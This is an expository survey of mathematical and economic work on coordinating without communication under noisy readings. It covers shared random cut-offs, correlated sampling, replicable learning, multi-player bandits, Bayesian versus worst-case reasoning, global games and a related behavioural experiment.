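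Far fewer bits are not enough. With k bits, some value of the shared number has probability at least 2^−k. After seeing that value, the players choose independently, so by Claim 1 they lose at least 0.5 on average at some u. The loss under the other values is never negative, so the overall expected loss at that u is at least 2^−(k+1). One shared coin flip therefore can't bring the worst loss below 1/4, however the players use it, and a loss of order √ε takes at least ½·log₂(1/ε) bits, up to an additive constant.

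Similar counts appear in work on algorithms meant to give the same result each time they run. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which two runs each estimate an unknown number to within ε₀ and then round the estimate to a grid. The runs share ℓ random bits, which select one of 2^ℓ grids, each shifted by 2ε₀ from the one before. At most one grid has a rounding boundary close enough to the true number to separate the two estimates, so the runs agree under all the others, and the chance of selecting a bad grid is at most 2^−ℓ. Reducing this chance again requires a wider range, because the rounded answer is accurate only to within (2^ℓ + 1)ε₀. Taylor's game has an extra factor of one half because her players still match half the time when the cut-off is a bad one.

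Hopkins and Moran (2025) show in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that, for any statistical task that can be solved with some fixed degree of repeatability and no shared bits, reducing the chance of disagreement to ρ takes at most log₂(1/ρ) shared bits plus a number that depends on the task. Zhang (2026) states a lower limit in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*. The shared number must have at least on the order of 1/ρ possible values, even when the task is to learn a yes-or-no function of just two points. This is also about log₂(1/ρ) bits, which matches the rate at which bits reduce mismatches in Taylor's game.

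## More players, more actions, and the same problem in learning theory

A random cut-off works in Taylor's game because each player can judge from one reading which of two options is better. In a game with many joint actions, each player has many noisy readings to compare, so there is no single line on which to place a cut-off. In an appendix to *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, Taylor has the players choose a whole joint action at random and then play their own parts in it.

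### Any number of players and actions

Suppose there are n players and m joint actions, where a joint action specifies what every player does. For example, three players with two buttons each have eight joint actions. Joint action a gives every player the payoff u(a), and player i has a reading V_i(a) that is within ε of u(a). The errors are otherwise arbitrary. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

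Each player gives joint action a the weight exp(c·V_i(a)) and divides by the total weight to get a probability. The players agree on the positive number c in advance, and a larger c favours the best-looking joint action more strongly. For two joint actions with readings of 1 and 0.9, the one with the higher reading gets a probability of 73% when c is 10 and 99.3% when c is 50.

All the players then see the same random number R between 0 and 1. Each player lays the joint actions' probabilities end to end along that interval, in an order they have all agreed on, and finds the joint action whose segment contains R. If that joint action is "player 1 left, player 2 right, player 3 right", player 3 presses right.

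Even with exact readings, the players lose some payoff by sometimes choosing a joint action that isn't the best. They choose a joint action whose payoff is y below the best with probability at most exp(−cy), so it adds at most y·exp(−cy) to the expected loss. This is at most 1/(ec), where e is about 2.718, so the total expected loss from all m joint actions is at most m/(ec).

They also lose when their readings lead them to different joint actions. To bound this loss, we can compare each player with an imaginary player who sees u exactly. An error of at most ε changes each weight by a factor of at most exp(cε), and the total weight by at most the same factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2cε). Every boundary between two stretches therefore moves by at most exp(2cε) − 1. A player chooses differently from the imaginary player only if R falls in one of these gaps, which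 has a probability of at most m(exp(2cε) − 1). With n players who could each go wrong, and at most B to lose, the total loss is at most

m/(ec) + n·m·(exp(2cε) − 1)·B.

Raising c reduces the first term and increases the second. Since exp(x) − 1 is at most 2x for x between 0 and 1, the second term is at most 4nmcεB when 2cε is at most 1. The two terms are equal at c = 1/(2√(e·nεB)), which gives a total of 4m√(nεB/e), or about 2.4·m·√(nεB). For any fixed game, this total goes to zero as the readings improve, at the same √ε rate as in the two-player game.

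However, the factor m makes the bound weak. In the original game with ε at 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1.94, although no payoff exceeds 2 and the random cut-off never loses more than 0.047. If ten players have two buttons each, there are 1,024 joint actions, and every extra player doubles that number.

### Correlated sampling

Part of the factor m comes from laying the probabilities end to end. Suppose one player gives each of ten joint actions a probability of 0.1, and another does the same except for giving the first 0.11 and the last 0.09. Each of the nine boundaries between actions then differs by 0.01 between the two players, so they mismatch 9% of the time even though their probabilities are almost the same.

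Computer scientists have a better method, called correlated sampling. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem as follows. Alice has a probability distribution P and Bob has a distribution Q over the same options. They can't communicate, but they share random numbers. Alice must choose an option with the probabilities in P, and Bob with those in Q, and they want to match as often as possible. The difficulty depends on the total variation distance δ between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of options, and is 0.01 in the example.

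A protocol due to Thomas Holenstein keeps the chance of a mismatch at or below 2δ/(1 + δ), however many options there are. It works like a shared sequence of darts thrown at a bar chart. Each dart lands at a random option and a random height between 0 and 1. Alice takes the first dart that lands below her probability for that option, and Bob does the same with his probabilities. The area under both charts is 1 − δ and the area under at least one is 1 + δ, so the first dart to land under either chart lands under both with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). When it does, Alice and Bob make the same choice. In the ten-option example, the protocol reduces mismatches from 9% to less than 2%.

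Someone who knew both P and Q could choose for both players and keep the chance of a mismatch down to δ. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), a survey of such problems, points out that when each player knows only one of the distributions, the lowest chance they can achieve is at most about twice that. If the players can also communicate, they can make the chance of a mismatch as small as they like. With only two options, Taylor's method already achieves δ, so the increase can arise only with three or more.

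Bavarian and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on Holenstein's bound in general. Their proof uses another small coordination game. Each of many options goes into Alice's set with probability p, and independently into Bob's set with the same probability. Each player must name an option from their own set, and they want these to match. Whatever Bob does, Alice does best by naming the option in her set that he names most often. This gives her a ranking of the options, and Bob's best reply is to follow the same ranking. They then match on an option only if it is in both sets and neither set contains a higher-ranked one. These chances add up to at most p/(2 − p). When p is 1 − δ, the uniform distributions over the two sets are about δ apart, and the players mismatch with probability at least 2δ/(1 + δ).

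Players can sometimes do better if they know more about how their distributions are related. Suppose there are three options, each player must choose evenly between two of them, and the players know that their pairs share exactly one option. Holenstein's bound allows them to match one time in three, but a protocol by Ronald Rivest lets them match half the time.

### A smaller loss in large games

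Correlated sampling removes the factor m from the second term of Taylor's bound, and a standard fact about entropy almost removes it from the first. The following calculation is this report's own and isn't in her post.

The weights exp(c·u(a)) give the distribution that maximises the expected payoff plus 1/c times the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This sum equals the best payoff for a distribution that always chooses the best joint action, which has zero entropy, so the sum for the weighted distribution must be at least as large. Entropy over m options is at most log m (natural logarithm), so the weighted distribution's expected payoff is at most log(m)/c below the best.

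For the mismatches, each player's probabilities differ from the imaginary player's by a factor of at most exp(2cε). The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at most 1 − exp(−2cε), which is at most 2cε. If everyone uses Holenstein's protocol with the same darts, each player differs from the imaginary one with probability at most 4cε. The total loss is then at most

log(m)/c + 4ncεB,

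and the best choice of c makes this 4√(nεB·log m). The factor m has become √(log m). The same random numbers can serve any number of players, because each player's choice depends only on the darts and their own distribution. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses a construction of this kind by Angel and Spinka, which links every pair in a whole family of distributions at once.

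A different sampling method also removes the factor n. Zhang uses shared exponential clocks, which are random waiting times, one for each joint action. Each player divides each waiting time by the joint action's weight and chooses the joint action with the smallest result. In effect, all the players add the same random bonus to their readings of a joint action and choose the one with the highest total. They all agree with the imaginary player if that player's choice would still win with every rival clock running λ = exp(2cε) times faster. A joint action with weight w, out of a total weight W, would still win with probability w/(w + λ(W − w)), which is at least w/(λW). Summing over the joint actions gives a probability of at least 1/λ that everyone agrees, however many players there are. The loss is therefore at most log(m)/c + 2cεB, and the best choice of c makes this 2√(2εB·log m).

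The table shows how accurate the readings must be for each bound to guarantee ten players with two buttons each a loss of at most a tenth of B:

| Bound | Largest permitted error, as a share of B |
|---|---|
| Taylor's | 1 part in 6.2 billion |
| Holenstein's protocol and the entropy bound | 1 part in 111,000 |
| Shared clocks and the entropy bound | 1 part in 5,500 |

These bounds are only sufficient. All three methods also require each player to consider every joint action, which soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. *Stability is Stable* (2023) notes that every known algorithm for correlated sampling takes exponential time in the worst case. The number of shared random bits can also be large, though Zhang shows that this isn't always necessary. When the options are the 2^d yes-or-no functions on d points, it is possible to learn replicably from the optimal order of data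 using a shared random number whose length grows only with log d, the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, and the logarithm of the permitted rate of disagreement.

### Replicable learning

Like Taylor's players, two research teams that repeat a study on fresh data see different samples from the same source and want to reach the same conclusion. Impagliazzo and colleagues mention that the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in cancer and blood research. Their standard for algorithms, which later authors call replicability, requires two runs on different samples with the same random seed to give identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ.

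The samples correspond to the players' readings, and the seed to R. Impagliazzo and colleagues round averages to randomly placed intervals. They also use a random cut-off to list the items that each make up at least about a fraction v of a population. The seed sets the cut-off slightly above or below v, so no item's true share is likely to be close to the cut-off.

Replicability requires more data. An ordinary algorithm needs on the order of 1/τ² tosses to tell apart the two coins in the earlier lower bound, whose chances of heads are 1/2 ± τ. A replicable one needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²), so reducing the rate of disagreement from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many tosses. The difficulty can grow slowly with the number of possible outputs, as it does in large games. Zhang proves that the amount of data needed to replicably learn one of M yes-or-no functions from error-free examples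 grows, in the worst case, with the square of log M.

### Replication without a shared seed

Two teams can't always share a seed, because they may work far apart or the first team may not have recorded it. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, ask how often the runs can agree without a shared seed.

Their argument resembles Taylor's when there are only two points to label, each plus or minus. One point always has the same label. The other, x, can appear more or less often in the data. Suppose x is common at first and has the label minus. We make it rarer until it disappears, then make it common again with the label plus. An accurate learner must label x minus at the beginning and plus at the end. For any fixed sample size, its probability of choosing plus changes continuously, so at some stage that probability is one half. Two independent runs then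 agree at most half the time. At that stage x is so rare that either label would be accurate enough, just as X and Y are equally good at the tie in Taylor's game.

With d points, Chase and colleagues vary d − 1 of these frequencies at once. They sort the learner's possible outputs into d groups. The first group contains the outputs that label every varying point plus, and the rest are grouped by the first varying point they label minus. Chase and colleagues then replace the intermediate value theorem with its many-dimensional counterpart, the Poincaré–Miranda theorem. It states that k continuous functions on a k-dimensional cube are all zero at some point if each changes sign between its own pair of opposite faces. In this proof, the functions are the differences between the first group's probability and each other group's probability. Where they are all zero, all d groups are equally likely,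 up to an arbitrarily small error, so no single output can have a probability much above 1/d.

This limit is exact for the task of learning arbitrary labels on d points. With 100 points, the best learner has one output that appears about 1% of the time, and no amount of data can raise this to 2%. For any learning task, the limit is 1/L, where L is the length of the shortest list that almost always contains the learner's output. The list may depend on the source of the data but not on the particular sample. A list of two is enough for functions that switch from minus to plus once along a line of points, however many points there are. Dixon and colleagues show that the shortest possible list for estimating the biases of d coins has d + 1 entries. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) shows that some of these limits hold even for very inaccurate learners.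 If a class of functions includes every labelling of some d points, the list needs at least d entries for any permitted error rate below one half.

*The Price of List Replicability* (2026) treats a short list and a shared seed as different ways to make an algorithm's output stable. A short list can help someone check a published result, because they can see whether their own result is on it. It doesn't help Taylor's players, because near a tie they already have a list of two, X and Y, and they get nothing if they choose different entries.

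### From a weak agreement to a strong one

Hopkins and Moran show that the highest probability η with which two runs can agree without a seed determines how long a seed must be. To make the runs agree more than half the time, the seed needs at least log₂(1/η) shared bits and at most one more. This log₂(1/η) is also the task-dependent number that they add to log₂(1/ρ) when the chance of disagreement must be at most ρ. For labels on eight points, η is 1/8, so ten bits are enough for 99% agreement.

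Their method runs the seedless algorithm many times and records how often each output appears. It then uses the seed to choose one of about 1/(ηρ) closely spaced cut-offs, and reports the first output, in a fixed order, whose frequency is above that cut-off. Two teams will get slightly different frequencies, so they may disagree if an output's true frequency is very close to the cut-off. But only about 1/η outputs can have frequencies this high, and each can cause disagreement at only one cut-off. With eight points and ρ at 1%, there are 800 cut-offs, and the teams might disagree at seven of them at most. This extends the random cut-off from Taylor's two options to any number of outputs.

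Hopkins and Moran state that agreement without a seed can't exceed one half for any non-trivial statistical task. Their argument applies whenever one can move continuously between two sources of data that have no acceptable answer in common. The limit resembles Claim 1, Taylor's proof that independent players lose at least 0.5 for some value of u. Both hold however accurate the observations are, but Claim 1 limits the payoff, while the learning result limits how often accurate algorithms agree. Agreement alone doesn't ensure a good payoff, since two players who always choose X agree every time and still lose 1 when u is 2.

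This difference matters when there are more than two options. A learner must almost always be accurate, and its rate of agreement is measured separately. Taylor's players can accept a slightly worse option if it helps them match, because both kinds of failure reduce the same payoff. So the 1/d limit doesn't show that players with d options must lose 1 − 1/d, which would need a separate proof.

Research teams can also communicate after seeing their data, whereas Taylor's players can't send each other anything once they have seen their readings. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) emphasises that sharing the seed is crucial and that teams can easily do it. Hopkins and Moran interpret the number of shared bits as the length of the public message that outsiders need to check a result. The first team can publish this message when it has finished.

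### Players who learn their payoffs as they go

In multi-player bandit problems, players receive their noisy evidence gradually. A bandit is a set of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average rewards. In each of T rounds, every player chooses one of K arms and sees only their own reward. Together, the n players want to use the n best arms and avoid collisions, where two players choose the same arm in the same round. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the game, and their estimates of the arms' average rewards soon differ.

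Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, give a strategy that uses shared randomness to avoid all collisions with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The players' total loss is at most of order n·K^(11/2)·√(T·log T), so their average loss per round goes to zero as T grows. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, had found such a strategy for two players and three arms, but it relied on a two-dimensional picture that was hard to extend.

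The case of three arms shows why this is difficult. Suppose arms 1 and 2 are best, and Alice uses arm 1 while Bob uses arm 2. If arm 3 overtakes arm 2, Bob moves to arm 3. If arm 2 then overtakes arm 1, Alice moves to arm 2, and if arm 1 then overtakes arm 3, Bob moves to arm 1. None of these moves risks a collision, even if one player notices the change before the other. Arms 1 and 2 are now the best pair again, but Alice and Bob have swapped arms. A rule based only on the current estimates must therefore have a boundary where the players swap, and they could collide if their estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

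The solution is to put narrow buffer zones along the boundary, where the players temporarily use a worse arm. For example, Alice can move from arm 1 to arm 3, then Bob from arm 2 to arm 1, and then Alice from arm 3 to arm 2. Only one player moves at each step, always to a free arm, so players who are one step apart don't collide. If the average rewards happened to lie in a buffer zone, the players would lose reward round after round. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use shared randomness to place the boundary, so that any given set of average rewards is unlikely to lie near it. The rewards must be fixed before the random numbers are drawn, but the source of these numbers can be public.

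Shared randomness serves a different purpose here than in Taylor's game, where a random cut-off makes mismatches rare. In the bandit strategy, the buffer zones prevent collisions, and the random boundary keeps the loss from the buffers low. Moving this boundary also causes less loss than moving Taylor's cut-off. Her players both choose the worse option when the cut-off is far from the tie, but Alice and Bob lose nothing by swapping two good arms, so they can vary where they swap quite freely. This helps explain why their average loss falls at about the same rate as the error in their estimates, rather than as the square root of that error.

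Players who meet repeatedly may not need a shared source of randomness. For two players whose rewards needn't follow any fixed averages, *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) begins with a strategy that uses both shared randomness and communication. It then removes the shared randomness and replaces the communication with the players' ability to see when they collide. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) uses neither shared randomness nor collision information, so a player who gets no reward can't tell whether they collided or chose a bad arm. The players still communicate by colliding deliberately, with extra checks to avoid mistaking an ordinary zero for a collision. One player privately picks a row in a table they all know and tells the others which row it is. The total loss grows only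 slightly faster than √T, although earlier researchers had conjectured that even two players must lose at least on the order of T^(2/3).

Gan's players start with private randomness and turn it into shared information, losing some rewards in the process. They need enough rounds to make up the loss. Taylor's players choose only once, so they must have the shared number before they act.

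## When shared randomness adds nothing

Taylor's remark that players with a common prior need no random numbers takes only a few lines to prove.

### Averaging over a known prior

Suppose the players have a prior over u and know how their readings depend on it. Take any pair of policies that uses R. For each possible value r of R, let W(r) be the expected payoff when R equals r, averaged over u and the readings. R carries no information about u or the readings, so the overall expected payoff is the average of W(r) over all values of r. For some r, W(r) is at least as high as this average. The players can agree on that r while planning and use it in place of R.

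The same argument applies to each player's private randomness in turn. So for any plan that uses random numbers, some plan without them does at least as well on average.

Suppose u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and ε is 0.01. Under the plain threshold rule, the players can mismatch only if u is within 0.01 of 1, which happens 1% of the time. In that range they mismatch a third of the time on average, and each mismatch causes a loss of about 1. The average loss is therefore about ε/3, or 0.0033, even though the loss at u = 1 is 0.5.

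Taylor's shared random cut-off does slightly worse under this prior than a fixed cut-off of 1. If both players use a cut-off c other than 1, they choose the worse option together whenever u falls clearly between 1 and c, which adds about (c − 1)²/4 to the average loss. Over Taylor's range of cut-offs, from 0.9 to 1.1, the added loss averages ε/12, or 0.0008. This raises the average loss by about a quarter, to 0.0042.

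### Can the players fix R in advance?

The comments under *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* contain a long dispute about what this implies. One commenter argued that R helps only because it is shared information that an adversary can't see, and that the result has little to do with randomness as such. If nobody chooses u to hurt the players, they should care about their average payoff over u, and then they don't need R. Players who always prepare for the worst should also prepare for the worst value of R, in which case R doesn't help.

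Another commenter asked why the players couldn't agree on R = 0.5 beforehand. With Taylor's formula, this puts the cut-off at 1, which gives the plain threshold rule again, with its loss of 0.5 at u = 1. The commenter replied that a randomly drawn R has the same defect, since every value of R is bad for some u.

Two statements are easy to confuse here:

- For every fixed value of R, there is some u at which the players lose at least 0.5.
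- For every u, the players' loss is small when averaged over R.

Both are true of Taylor's policies when the readings are accurate. The first follows from Claim 1, because players who have fixed R choose independently, and the second is Claim 2. Fixing R in advance therefore gives up the guarantee, even if it is sensible for players with a prior.

Several commenters also argued about whether R has to come after u. It doesn't, as long as u doesn't depend on R. The players could draw R at their planning meeting and write it down, but they would have to draw it at random rather than choose it.

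If they play many times, they could reuse the same number, although their results would then vary more. Suppose u is exactly 1 in each of 1,000 rounds and ε is 0.01. They can expect about 33 mismatches whether they draw a new R for each round or use a single R for all of them. With a single R, however, they have no mismatches nine times in ten, and otherwise they mismatch in about a third of the rounds on average.

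We can therefore determine by logic whether a fixed R can serve the same purpose, but not whether players who face no adversary should want a guarantee for every u.

### The case for a guarantee

One commenter defended guarantees by arguing that people often want to prove that a method works well without making strong assumptions about its environment. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior and updates it on evidence, could prove that the method works well on average under that prior. But the commenter considered the true prior hopelessly hard to specify. A wiser Bayesian would want a result that holds for the real distribution, whatever it is, and would need randomness to get it.

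Taylor compares the two approaches to two versions of Quicksort, a method for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, divides the other items into those below it and those above it, and then sorts each part in the same way. The version that always picks the first item makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. If the list is already sorted, that version makes 499,500 comparisons, because every pivot leaves all the remaining items on one side. The version that picks pivots at random makes about 11,000 on average, whatever the initial order.

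Taylor grants that a "Bayesian" Quicksort, which would choose its pivots based on assumptions about the lists it will sort, would do better than the randomised version if those assumptions were accurate. The randomised version is simpler, easier to prove things about, and works even if someone chooses the list to slow it down. But it needs random numbers on only one computer, whereas Taylor's players have to share theirs.

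Sorted lists often arise without malice, and near-ties may be common in a coordination game too, for example if two suppliers keep matching each other's prices. Suppose the players expect u to be uniform between 0 and 2, but it is always within 0.001 of 1. The plain threshold rule then loses about 0.5 every time, while Taylor's random cut-off loses about 0.033. If the uniform prior is right, the random cut-off loses only 0.0008 more than the plain rule, which is far less than it saves when the prior is wrong in this way.

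A Bayesian can reply that anyone who suspects such a cluster should include it in the prior. The players could then move the cut-off to 1.01, so that both always choose X when u is 1. This raises their average loss under the uniform prior by only about 0.00004. They can avoid any cluster with an equally small increase in loss if they know where it is, so the disagreement is about whether they know enough to place the cut-off. Taylor limits her claim in the same way, recommending a guarantee if someone chooses u to maximise the loss, or if the environment is too hard to model for the players to find a policy under which ties are rare.

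The players may not know their own prior. Lopez-Wild argues in *Testing for Priors* that in common statistical problems people are uncertain which prior best represents their beliefs. He proposes using ideas from algorithmic randomness to find one.

Another commenter suggested that a Bayesian could want randomness if the environment might contain something that searches the agent's decision procedure for its worst input. This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, which assumes the distribution of u stays the same when the players fix R. Here, u could change in response to the value they fixed.

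### The worst prior

The two standards are connected, because a plan whose loss never exceeds L also has an average loss of at most L under any prior. With ε at 0.01, the best random cut-off calculated earlier never loses more than 0.042. By the averaging argument, for any given prior, some fixed cut-off has an average loss of at most 0.042. Players who know the prior can therefore find a good plan without randomness, even if the prior is the worst one possible.

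A uniform prior on u between 0.885 and 1.115 is harder than one between 0 and 2. Players who use a cut-off of 1 lose about 0.029 on average, because near-ties are much more common. If they always choose X, they avoid mismatches but again lose about 0.029, because they miss a better option half the time. No other single cut-off does noticeably better. A random cut-off can't beat the best fixed one on average, so it loses at least about 0.029 at some u. The smallest worst-case loss that a random cut-off can achieve is therefore between 0.029 and 0.042.

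This connection is exact by the minimax theorem. For players with shared randomness, the lowest worst-case loss equals the lowest average loss they could achieve if they knew the prior and it was the worst one for them. The theorem applies even though u can take infinitely many values, because the loss varies continuously with u.

The theorem also requires the set of available plans to be convex, meaning the players can mix any two plans and get the corresponding average of their losses. Shared randomness makes this possible because one coin can select the same plan for both players. With separate coins, the players may follow different plans, so independent choices don't form a convex set and the theorem doesn't cover them.

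With ε at 0.01, independent players can keep their average loss to 0.042 or less under any prior they know in advance, but no single plan of theirs has a worst loss below 0.5. Better readings don't close this gap, because they shrink only the first figure. Shared randomness closes it by lowering the worst loss players can guarantee by nearly half a unit, but it doesn't help players who already know the prior.

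### Icard on when to randomise

Philosophers and statisticians have long argued about whether a single person should ever randomise. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states the Bayesian objection in terms of convexity. If the value of a mixture of actions is never more than the weighted average of the actions' values, the best action is at least as good as any mixture. Expected utility under a prior has this property because the value of a mixture equals that average. Showing that randomising is strictly better therefore requires valuing actions in some other way.

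A guarantee is one such way. A mixture's worst-case payoff can be higher than that of any strategy in it, because the strategies can have different worst cases, as Taylor's cut-offs do.

Icard sees two good reasons to randomise. One is that a person who has run out of time to think should take the option that looks best, which may involve randomising. This fits the argument about intractable priors, but it makes randomness a stopgap. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who claimed that every randomised method has a better non-random alternative that requires more thought. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, attributed the need for randomisation to people's imperfections, or to the fact that an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

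Icard's discussion of medical trials illustrates Savage's last point. Researchers who only want to learn whether a treatment works can assign patients in whatever way they expect to be most informative. They have more reason to randomise if they want to convince a regulator, who has different beliefs and may find fault with any particular assignment. Similarly, a guarantee in Taylor's game is useful to someone who designs a plan for players without knowing their situation or their prior.

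Icard's other reason is limited memory, and it applies even to someone who has a prior and unlimited time to plan. In one of his examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions, each with a 10% chance of a patrol. A ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power of K, because each stop adds more wear than the last. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, at an expected cost of 27.1.

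A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs 70, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to 27.4.

This is consistent with the averaging argument, by which some fixed outcome of the coin tosses must do at least as well as random ones. Such an outcome exists, for example "skip the 4th, 15th and 29th signs", but the driver would have to count signs to use it. The argument depends on the players being able to carry out the plan they get by fixing the random numbers. Taylor's players can, because they act only once and need to remember only one cut-off.

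Limited memory can make randomness useful, even in a simple guessing problem. Icard describes an agent with only two internal states that watches a coin and must guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start. The best agent without randomness guesses 99% until it sees the first tails, then guesses 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once. An agent that has about a 3% chance of returning to its first guess each time it sees heads is right at least 77% of the time at any point after the first few dozen tosses.

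### Ambiguity and the timing of the toss

The commenter said that ultra-cautious players should also fear the worst value of R. This raises a question that recurs in work on ambiguity, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a person wins £100 for guessing the colour of the next ball. Betting on either colour guarantees nothing, because the urn may contain no balls of that colour. If the person picks the colour by tossing a fair coin, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains.

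But once the coin has landed, the person holds an ordinary bet on one colour, which guarantees nothing. Tossing the coin therefore adds nothing for someone who works out the worst case separately for each result, though it gives a 50% chance of winning to someone who works it out once, before the toss. Theorists disagree about which method a rational person who dislikes ambiguity would use.

The same choice arises in Taylor's game. Suppose ε is 0.01 and R is 0.3, which puts the cut-off at 0.96. The players now know that they will lose about half a unit if u is 0.96. A player who recalculated the guarantee at this point would find it no better than that of the plain threshold rule. Claim 2 therefore describes the plan before anyone sees R, and the players benefit from it only if they then stick to the plan.

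The benefit is still real. If u is fixed and R is independent of it, the players rarely mismatch over many draws of R. The ultra-cautious objection shows only that some people wouldn't value making failure rare, because they care whether it is possible at all.

### When noise selects an equilibrium

So far the players have been able to agree on a plan. Economists have also studied games where players get noisy readings and can't agree on a plan. In these games, called global games, the noise can help determine what the players do. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published a founding paper on them in 1993.

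*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2021) uses a game of this kind, in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets θ, whatever the other does. A player who invests gets 63 if the other also invests and 47 if not. This isn't a common-payoff game, because the players get different amounts if only one of them invests.

If θ is below 47, investing is best whatever the other player does, and if θ is above 63, not investing is best. In between, when the players know θ exactly, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and another for neither to invest. Standard theory doesn't determine which one they will reach.

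Now suppose each player sees θ with a small independent error. A player whose reading is just above 47 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's reading is below 47, in which case the other will certainly invest. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at least about 55, which is more than θ, so this player invests too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher readings, up to 55, where an even chance of 63 or 47 is worth as much as not investing. Similar reasoning rules out investing for readings from 63 down to 55. In the only remaining equilibrium, each player invests if their reading is below 55.

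This equilibrium isn't the best one for the players. When θ is 60, each gets 60, but both would get 63 if both invested. It also doesn't prevent mismatches, because readings can still fall on opposite sides of 55. Noise selects a threshold rule here, and near the threshold the players fail in the same way Taylor's players do.

The argument wouldn't select a plan in Taylor's game, because it needs cases at each end in which one action is best whatever the partner does. Even when u is 2, a player who expects the partner to choose X should choose X. Both players always choosing X is therefore still an equilibrium however noisy the readings are, and so is both always choosing Y.

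### An experiment on cognitive noise

Frydman and Nunnari tested whether people behave as if they saw θ with an error even when it is printed on the screen. They recruited 300 people in the UK, who each played 300 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Both partners saw the same two-digit number for θ, and nobody learned the results of earlier rounds. θ varied around 55, with a standard deviation of 20 for half the participants and about 4.5 for the other half.

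The main analysis covers 50,129 decisions with θ between 47 and 63, so it compares the two groups on the same games. The share of people investing fell gradually as θ rose, by about 4 percentage points per unit in the group with widely varying values and about 6 in the other. If everyone had followed the same exact cut-off, the share would have dropped suddenly there. Partners made the same choice 60.5% of the time in the first group and 63.8% in the second.

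A gradual fall could also occur if each person had an exact cut-off but the cut-offs differed. Frydman and Nunnari therefore estimated a cut-off and a level of noise for each person. The cut-offs were about equally spread out in the two groups, but the average noise was 14.4 units in the group with widely varying values and 5.9 in the other. They explain the difference in noise by supposing that people process numbers more precisely when they expect them to fall in a narrow range. In their model, noise is proportional to the spread of θ, so it should be about 4.5 times as large in the first group. The estimated noise was only about 2.4 times as large, so the model predicts the direction of the difference correctly but overestimates its size.

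People also took longest to decide when θ was 54 or 55, close to the predicted cut-off. This pattern fits Lamport's argument that decisions are slowest near a balance point, although Frydman and Nunnari derive it from models in which people gather evidence until they are confident enough to act.

In a second experiment, 100 people played against a computer that they knew would invest only if θ was below 55. They no longer had to guess what a partner would do, and their best reply was to copy the computer's rule. They still broke that rule in 15.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% for people in the first experiment who faced human partners and the same spread of θ. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that about half of the noise comes from processing θ and the rest from uncertainty about the partner.

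Some of the errors against the computer could be slips in choosing, but if people knew exactly what each action was worth, there would be no obvious reason for their slips to depend on the range of earlier games. Woodford (2025) explains in a lecture that the source of the errors matters for coordination because people can still have common knowledge of which game they are playing if they err only in comparing their options, but not if each has a noisy picture of the game itself. *Information-Constrained Coordination of Economic Behavior* presents a later model in which players rely on a compressed representation of the game. It reproduces both the gradual change in behaviour and its dependence on the range of payoffs.

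These results make the noiseless version of Taylor's problem more realistic, because participants didn't switch abruptly even when they saw the number itself. But they couldn't plan together or use a shared random number, so the experiments don't show how much either would have helped.

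## Opponents, partly shared randomness and quantum signals

Players who know the prior can fix their shared number in advance and do just as well on average. This fails against an opponent who knows their plan and responds to it, because fixing the number lets the opponent predict exactly what they will do.

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) measures how much shared randomness helps a team against such an opponent. In its simplest team game, Ada and Bertrand play against the Devil. All three say heads or tails at the same time, and the team wins if the choices all match. The Devil knows the team's plan but can't see the random numbers the team uses.

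If Ada and Bertrand say heads independently with probabilities p and q, the Devil picks whichever side is worse for them, so they win with probability min(pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)). The best they can do is toss separate fair coins and win a quarter of the time. With one shared coin they always match each other and win half the time. If the Devil had to commit first, they could win half the time without a coin by both saying the side he was more likely to choose. The shared coin therefore removes the whole disadvantage of revealing their plan first, as the minimax theorem implies.

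When Claude joins the team, all four choices must match. The team wins 1/8 of the time if its three members toss separate coins, 1/4 of the time if only Ada and Bertrand share a coin and Claude tosses his own, and still 1/2 of the time if all three see the same coin.

### Dice shared in pairs

Suppose instead that each pair of team members shares a die (a random number between 0 and 1) that the third can't see. Each member then sees two of the three dice. If Ada and Bertrand use the die they share and Claude uses one of his, the team again wins 1/4 of the time.

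A natural attempt to do better is for each member to say heads if their two numbers add up to at most 1. This plan also wins exactly 1/4 of the time. (Brice and colleagues give 1/6, but that is the probability that all three numbers together add up to at most 1. It leaves out rolls such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, on which everyone also says heads.)

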